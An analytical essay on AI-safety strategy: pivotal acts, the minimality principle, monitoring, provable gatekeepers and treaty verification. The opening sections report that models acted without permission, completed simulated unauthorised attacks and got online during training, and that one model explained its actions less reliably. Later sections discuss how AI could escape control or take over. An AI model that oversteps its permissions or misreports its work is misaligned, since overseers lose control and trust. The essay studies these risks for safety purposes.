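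In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission and less reliably explained what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between a more persistent model and one that avoids unauthorised actions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying of safety and alignment that "there's a trade-off".

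This trade-off is relevant because a pivotal act would probably need a very persistent system. But it concerns alignment, because the problem was what Astra chose to do. It also comes from comparing one model with its predecessor. OpenAI is still refining the underlying model and may find that a fixable training fault caused the problem.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated security tests on three OpenAI models, looking for a particular kind of unauthorised attack. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%. However, GPT-5.5 faced fewer tests, OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the models may have behaved differently because they suspected a simulation.

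These rates also depend on both how often a model is able to complete such an attack and how often it is willing to. If Sol was able to in 30% of runs and willing to in 21% of those, its rate would be 6.3%. Astra could reach 29.2% with the same ability if it was almost always willing, or with much greater ability if it was only slightly more willing than Sol. S depends on ability alone, so the rise in the rate doesn't show how much closer Astra is to S than Sol was.

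### Two ways to read the incidents

A supporter of Yudkowsky could argue that AI systems are becoming able to do harm before they are capable enough to end the danger. According to Greenblatt, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the July incident, and the same model did badly when Kirgis and colleagues tested it on open-ended research. So at least one model could take part in a serious break-in before it could write an acceptable research paper. If this order continues, AI systems will be able to escape control well before they can invent anything that ends the danger, and D will be above S.

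Defenders of limited AI can reply that nobody has seen a harm close to the level that defines S. OpenAI says the July events didn't affect its customers' data or its products, and the institute's attacks were all simulated. Human criminals break into companies every year without threatening humanity, so a break-in may not require more than human ability. A wide range of systems could still be able to do this sort of damage, and much useful work, without being able to cause a global catastrophe.

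The second reading fits the definitions better. A system doesn't stop being passively safe when it does something illegal or expensive. But the July incident should worry anyone who plans to work just below S, because OpenAI misjudged what its agents could do and took days to find out. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody knows how much damage they could have done if they had been trying to cause it. A project that might underestimate its system by ten points has to stop at least ten points below S, so a four-point gap between D and S is too small to help it.

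### Why the levels keep moving

D tends to rise as more groups become able to build dangerous AI, because an act that would stop three companies may not stop three hundred. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents. In a forum discussion, one commenter argued that governments and large companies would keep a sizeable lead over individuals and could contain a home-made AI by denying it resources and exposing its plans. If they kept that lead and could turn it into protection, D would rise more slowly, because the act wouldn't have to prevent every dangerous system from being built.

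Better defences, such as monitoring, can lower D, since they leave less for a pivotal act to do, and raise S, since the same AI can do less damage in a world that is harder to attack. When another OpenAI agent got online during training in September, the company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint, though the run continued for about another two and a half hours. The alert came much faster than in July, but the September incident was different and much smaller. S can also fall without any change in the AI if people connect it to more computers, laboratories and robots.

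A good alignment method would let people use systems above S without raising S itself. H rises when people get better tools or governments become more willing to cooperate.

Suppose that today D is 60, S is 50 and the most capable AI is at 45. Rivals push D up by 2 points a year, and better defences push S up by 4. S will catch up with D in five years, when both are at 70. But if the most capable AI gains 10 points a year, it will pass S in ten months, long before any system could be both safe and strong enough.

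If it gains 4.5 points a year instead, it will reach D in six years, at 72, when S is at 74. A weak pivotal act would then be possible with two points to spare. After the July incident, OpenAI said it would keep its safeguards ahead of its models' abilities, "including pacing capabilities when needed". In this example, that kind of restraint makes the act possible, provided that rivals show it too. But a slower pace helps only if S is rising faster than D. If rivals raised D by 4 points a year, the same rate as S, S would stay ten points below D however long everyone waited.

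## Searching for the least dangerous act that would suffice

If D is above S, every system strong enough to end the danger is also strong enough to cause a catastrophe. Builders could still choose between acts that require a system only slightly above S and acts that require one far above it. Yudkowsky's rule for choosing among them is the minimality principle. According to Arbital's *Minimality principle*, the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the AGIs right behind it from destroying the world six months later.

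The principle assumes that a slightly more powerful AI is slightly more dangerous, so nobody should use more power than the job needs. One forum commenter described the aim as using the dumbest AI that could make a plan succeed. That AI might still be far better than people at its subject.

### Counting thoughts instead of actions

Under this principle, the least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if its actions look alarming. Suppose one AI tries to talk every head of government into banning advanced AI, while another designs a machine that scans brains. By this standard the first plan is more dangerous, even though talking sounds much safer. The designer mostly has to understand matter, while the persuader has to work out what each leader wants, fears and will believe, and it could use the same skill on its operators.

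This measure leaves out how other people react. A government that mistook the scanner for a weapon might attack the laboratory, even if the AI's reasoning had been harmless. Critics of pivotal acts have similarly argued that such plans look hostile and encourage rivals to strike first. So builders still have to consider how an act looks to others when judging whether it would work.

The same rule applies to how the AI searches for plans. Arbital's example is that searching for strategies across every subject at once is dangerous but sometimes necessary, so the AI should do it rarely and with permission, and people should check the results. Most of its searches would stay within one subject. Suppose each unrestricted search has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful plan that nobody catches. The chance of at least one such plan would be about 63% over a thousand searches and about 2% over twenty.

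### Three places to look

The open problem of designing a "relevant limited AI" includes finding a task for it. Arbital suggests three kinds:

- The goal is exceptionally easy to specify, so the AI is less likely to satisfy its instructions in some extreme way that nobody intended.
- An AI that runs known algorithms and doesn't improve itself can do the task, which avoids the problems of self-modification.
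- The AI has so few options that people can foresee everything it might do, yet one of those options is a trustworthy solution that people couldn't have found otherwise.

An easily specified goal and a known algorithm each remove only one difficulty. According to Arbital, the goal would help if somebody had already found a trustworthy way to limit the AI's impact, and the algorithm would help if somebody already had a trustworthy design for an agent that runs it. A very small set of options removes more of the danger, but nobody has found a pivotal use for the best example, the sealed theorem-prover.

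Uploading doesn't clearly fit any of the three. Its goal sounds simple, but an error that looks tiny to an engineer might ruin the simulated mind. Arbital lists as a separate problem how to tell an AI to simulate a brain accurately enough that the result isn't "crazy or psychotic".

### A search in five steps

The principle and the open problem together suggest a procedure:

1. Name the act, including whatever people must do after the AI has finished.
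2. List the thinking that each part requires.
3. Mark the dangerous parts, such as modelling people, planning against opponents, designing AI and searching across every subject.
4. Try to replace the dangerous parts with human work or simpler tools.
5. Test what is left against the four conditions: the AI is passively safe, the act is sufficient, people can't already do it, and it needs the AI.

Treaty verification, as a pivotal act, includes the agreement, the inspections and governments' response to cheating. Somebody has to negotiate, count chips, interpret power readings and judge whether a rival's AI model breaks the rules. Negotiating requires a deep understanding of people, and judging models requires a deep understanding of AI. Human diplomats can negotiate, and human inspectors with cameras and meters can do much of the monitoring.

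Judging a rival's model is harder to replace, because each side wants to keep its model secret. A better tool might be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on AI safety, points out that someone who receives a proof from a party they don't trust needs good reason to believe it concerns the system in question. Otherwise, a government could submit a valid proof about a harmless model while running a different one. She says existing methods need further work before they can handle this problem at the necessary scale.

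Applied to four candidate acts, the procedure gives these results:

| Act | Most dangerous thinking | Possible replacement | Main doubt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading researchers | Designing molecular machines, and deciding which details of a brain affect thought | Slower conventional scanners, and scientists who compare simulated animals with real ones | Sufficiency, because rivals may finish first |
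| Enhancing human intelligence | Predicting how a change to the brain affects thought and character | Trials on volunteers, or embryo selection | Sufficiency, because results may come decades late |
| Alignment research | Reasoning about deception, human values and how to build minds | People do the conceptual work, and AI runs experiments that have a clear score | Sufficiency, because the conceptual work may still take too long |
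| Treaty verification | Judging a rival's models, and persuading governments | Inspectors, meters, diplomats and perhaps zero-knowledge proofs | Need for the AI, because the remaining obstacle may be political |

Step 4 makes every act safer, but it also makes each one slower or leaves the AI with less to contribute, much as Yudkowsky would predict. The remaining doubts are mostly about time and politics, though, and people can do more about those than about an AI already too strong to control. Treaty verification seems to need the least dangerous thinking of the four acts, but it may also be the one where governments need AI least.

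### Safest first

A more dangerous act can be the better one to attempt. Suppose act A has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and, if it doesn't, a 30% chance of ending the danger. Act B has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance of ending the danger. The overall chance of success is 28.5% for A and 63% for B. If people can try only one, they should choose B despite its greater risk of catastrophe.

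If they can try B after A has failed harmlessly, their chance of success rises to about 70%. Starting with the safer act is therefore a good idea only if its failure leaves enough time for another attempt. Yudkowsky's rule avoids this problem because it applies only to acts that would suffice, but nobody choosing between real plans will be certain which acts those are.

### Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, started from nearly the same problem as Arbital. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), he asked how to build an AI that would help to end the acute risk period ethically without creating catastrophic risks worse than the existing ones. He proposed separating three jobs that a single AI might otherwise do together: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting.

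The plan rests on four hypotheses. The first is that AI systems can help people build a scientific model of the world that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period and that people understand as well as existing science. The second is that people can describe, within that model, a set of harms whose absence would make humanity's survival very likely. The third is that a program can check that an AI's plan avoids those harms, even if an untrusted AI helps with the checking. The fourth is that builders can limit how long the AI acts, perhaps to a few decades, so that it doesn't permanently determine the future. Davidad thought that if any of these were false, people would find out before using the system, so the plan would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

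davidad expected this AI to build infrastructure on a planetary scale, so it would not be weak. He relied on proof to make it safe. A commenter who summarised part of the proposal noted that finding a plan that passes the check may amount to building and aligning an AGI, and that the AI looking for one will also be looking for gaps in the theorem. Another commenter thought the idea far too ambitious and wanted to begin with simulated worlds much simpler than this one.

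Dalrymple developed the idea into a programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within agreed limits. The proposal follows the scheme of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which combines a formal statement of what counts as safe, a model of the world and a verifier. To protect an electricity grid, for instance, AI systems would help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a limit on the chance of a blackout. Other AI systems would train a controller and search for a proof that the controller stays within the limit. A small, trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

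A safe way to run power grids wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, but Dalrymple hoped that enough successes like this would change what governments and companies thought was in their interest. In his simplified model, developers can choose to cooperate by using superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over. He judged that people expected this route to take 30 years of research and earn 3% as much as unrestricted AI, in which case nobody would want to cooperate. If a successful programme convinced them that it would take 13 years and earn 6% as much, cooperating would become a rational choice.

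Faster progress in AI changed this plan. In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled the programme's machine learning branch shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes him as saying that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no team, because he now expected ordinary AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the branch into tools for modelling and proof.

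It later dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and shifted its applications towards computer security. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple, who became technical adviser, as director of the £59 million programme. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

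There is good reason to think the new work will be useful. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which software with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Writing such proofs has taken enormous effort, but AI could greatly reduce it.

But the programme no longer has a plan for ending the acute risk period. Its original plan failed the sufficiency test in the five-step search once agreement between developers looked unlikely. ARIA didn't conclude that gatekeepers were impossible, so a slower race or more willing governments could make that plan attractive again.

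### A gentler act by a stronger AI

Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public about such risks, wants to minimise how oppressive the act would be. In *We should think about the pivotal act again*, Barten (2025) argues that burning all GPUs would require an unstated second step, in which the AI suppresses humanity forever to stop people from building new ones. He therefore sees the act as social and oppressive, though people usually describe it as technical.

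In his alternative, an aligned superintelligence demonstrates that it could take over the world, without hurting anyone and preferably without breaking the law. It shows people at least one reliable way to regulate AI globally. Then it repairs any damage, returns any power it has taken and switches itself off. People can then choose to regulate AI or wait for another superintelligence, which may be less benevolent.

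Barten's act is much gentler than burning all GPUs, but it would be among the most dangerous under the minimality principle because the AI must know how to defeat every government on Earth, understand how frightened people will respond and then give up its power. A commenter objected that a pivotal act is supposed to buy time while nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Barten replied that an unaligned one would kill everyone at once, so somebody must first solve alignment at least well enough to prevent that. He is therefore describing what to do with a strong, aligned system and doesn't offer a way to avoid building one.

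His act may not be sufficient either, since people could watch the demonstration and still fail to agree on rules. But his criticism of the older proposal is a good reason for step 1 to include what happens after the act, because an act that seems complete once all the chips are burned may require many years of force.

### Problems a limited system can hide

Yudkowsky recommends thinking first about a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own, and listing everything that could go wrong with it. The list can then serve as a checklist for step 3. He sees a danger in starting with limited systems, a practice Arbital calls "premature pruning". Someone who begins with a brain-scanning AI may assume that it can't redesign itself, and so never ask how it would behave if it could.

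In a discussion with Yudkowsky about systems that wait for human instructions, Christiano said the restriction added relatively little safety while putting the system at an incredible disadvantage. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build safely than a cautious AI that follows orders, but he left some probability that it would be only 1% harder. That could happen if nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its builders specify and in keeping its goals stable. In that case, finding the least demanding act would make the AI only slightly easier to build safely.

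Another criticism is that the search replaces a messy problem with a tidier but even harder one. A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. If such events hardly ever happen, looking for one may be a poor way to make the world safer. One answer, from a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, is to search for both acts and processes and choose whichever is most likely to succeed. The five steps also work for a process, since people can list the thinking each participant's AI has to do.

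### Danger without a unit

Nobody can measure how dangerous a line of thought is. Arbital gives examples but no scale, and its advice to make unrestricted searches visible to programmers works only if programmers can tell when one is happening, which they can't do reliably with current language models.

People can still compare some acts without a scale. One act is more dangerous than another if it needs all the same abilities plus a further dangerous one. For example, designing a brain scanner and defeating every rival laboratory is more dangerous than only designing the scanner. But this doesn't help to compare uploading with enhancement, because each may need dangerous thinking that the other can avoid. To choose between them, builders have to guess whether an AI that understands matter is more dangerous than one that understands people.

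Even a guess is better than judging plans only by how violent they look. But a guess would be a poor basis for claiming that a particular system is passively safe, and the procedure's last step requires that claim.

### When the extra time runs out early

An act can also stop every rival and still leave people short of time. Thomas Cederborg's *Shutting down all competing AI projects* (2024) imagines people who have repeatedly enhanced their own intelligence, trying each new method on only a quarter of the group. They build a limited AI that uploads them, removes the threat from every other project and keeps them all calm and sane. They may launch a sovereign AI if a majority agrees, and they plan to spend a very long time deciding what it should aim for.

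Then the newest and cleverest members realise that the latest enhancement has changed their values. The other members can vote to exclude them if they find out. So although no outside rival is left, the group is in a hurry again, because its newest members have a reason to persuade everyone to launch a sovereign while they can still influence its design.

Haste would be dangerous because a flaw in an AI's goal can go unnoticed for a long time. Cederborg's example is Parliamentarian CEV, a fairly prominent proposal for combining everyone's wishes into a goal for an AI. It gave extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and nobody noticed for years. The enhanced group might not be good at finding such flaws either. Cederborg compares them to people who can put a man on the Moon but may be bad at predicting how the project will affect society.

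The scenario is very specific, but it doesn't depend on enhancement. Cederborg also imagines a limited AI controlled by ordinary voters, who need a two-thirds majority to launch a sovereign. If the majority is shrinking, its members have the same reason to hurry. A waiting period that no majority could shorten would help, but somebody would have to choose its length before knowing how much time the analysis needs. The sufficiency test should therefore cover the people who receive the extra time as well as the rivals the act is meant to stop.

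### Searching or stopping

If governments could halt dangerous AI development with existing technology, people might do better to campaign for a halt than to look for a weak pivotal act. The search could also do harm, because officials who hear that a safe technical solution may be coming have an excuse to put off an unpopular agreement.

The two efforts overlap more than this suggests. The search favours treaty verification, which a halt would need anyway. Some forum users have applied a similar method to policy, first asking which measures would gain a lot of time, however unpleasant, and then looking for more acceptable ways to get the same result. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts moving people and money from riskier AI work to other work as one way of slowing down. To do this, a government would have to decide which work was riskier, and a ranking of dangerous kinds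 of thinking would help.

Money and public attention are limited, though, and the halt is more urgent. A halt gets harder to agree on as more groups become able to build dangerous AI, while the search for safer acts could continue during a halt with much less risk of running out of time.
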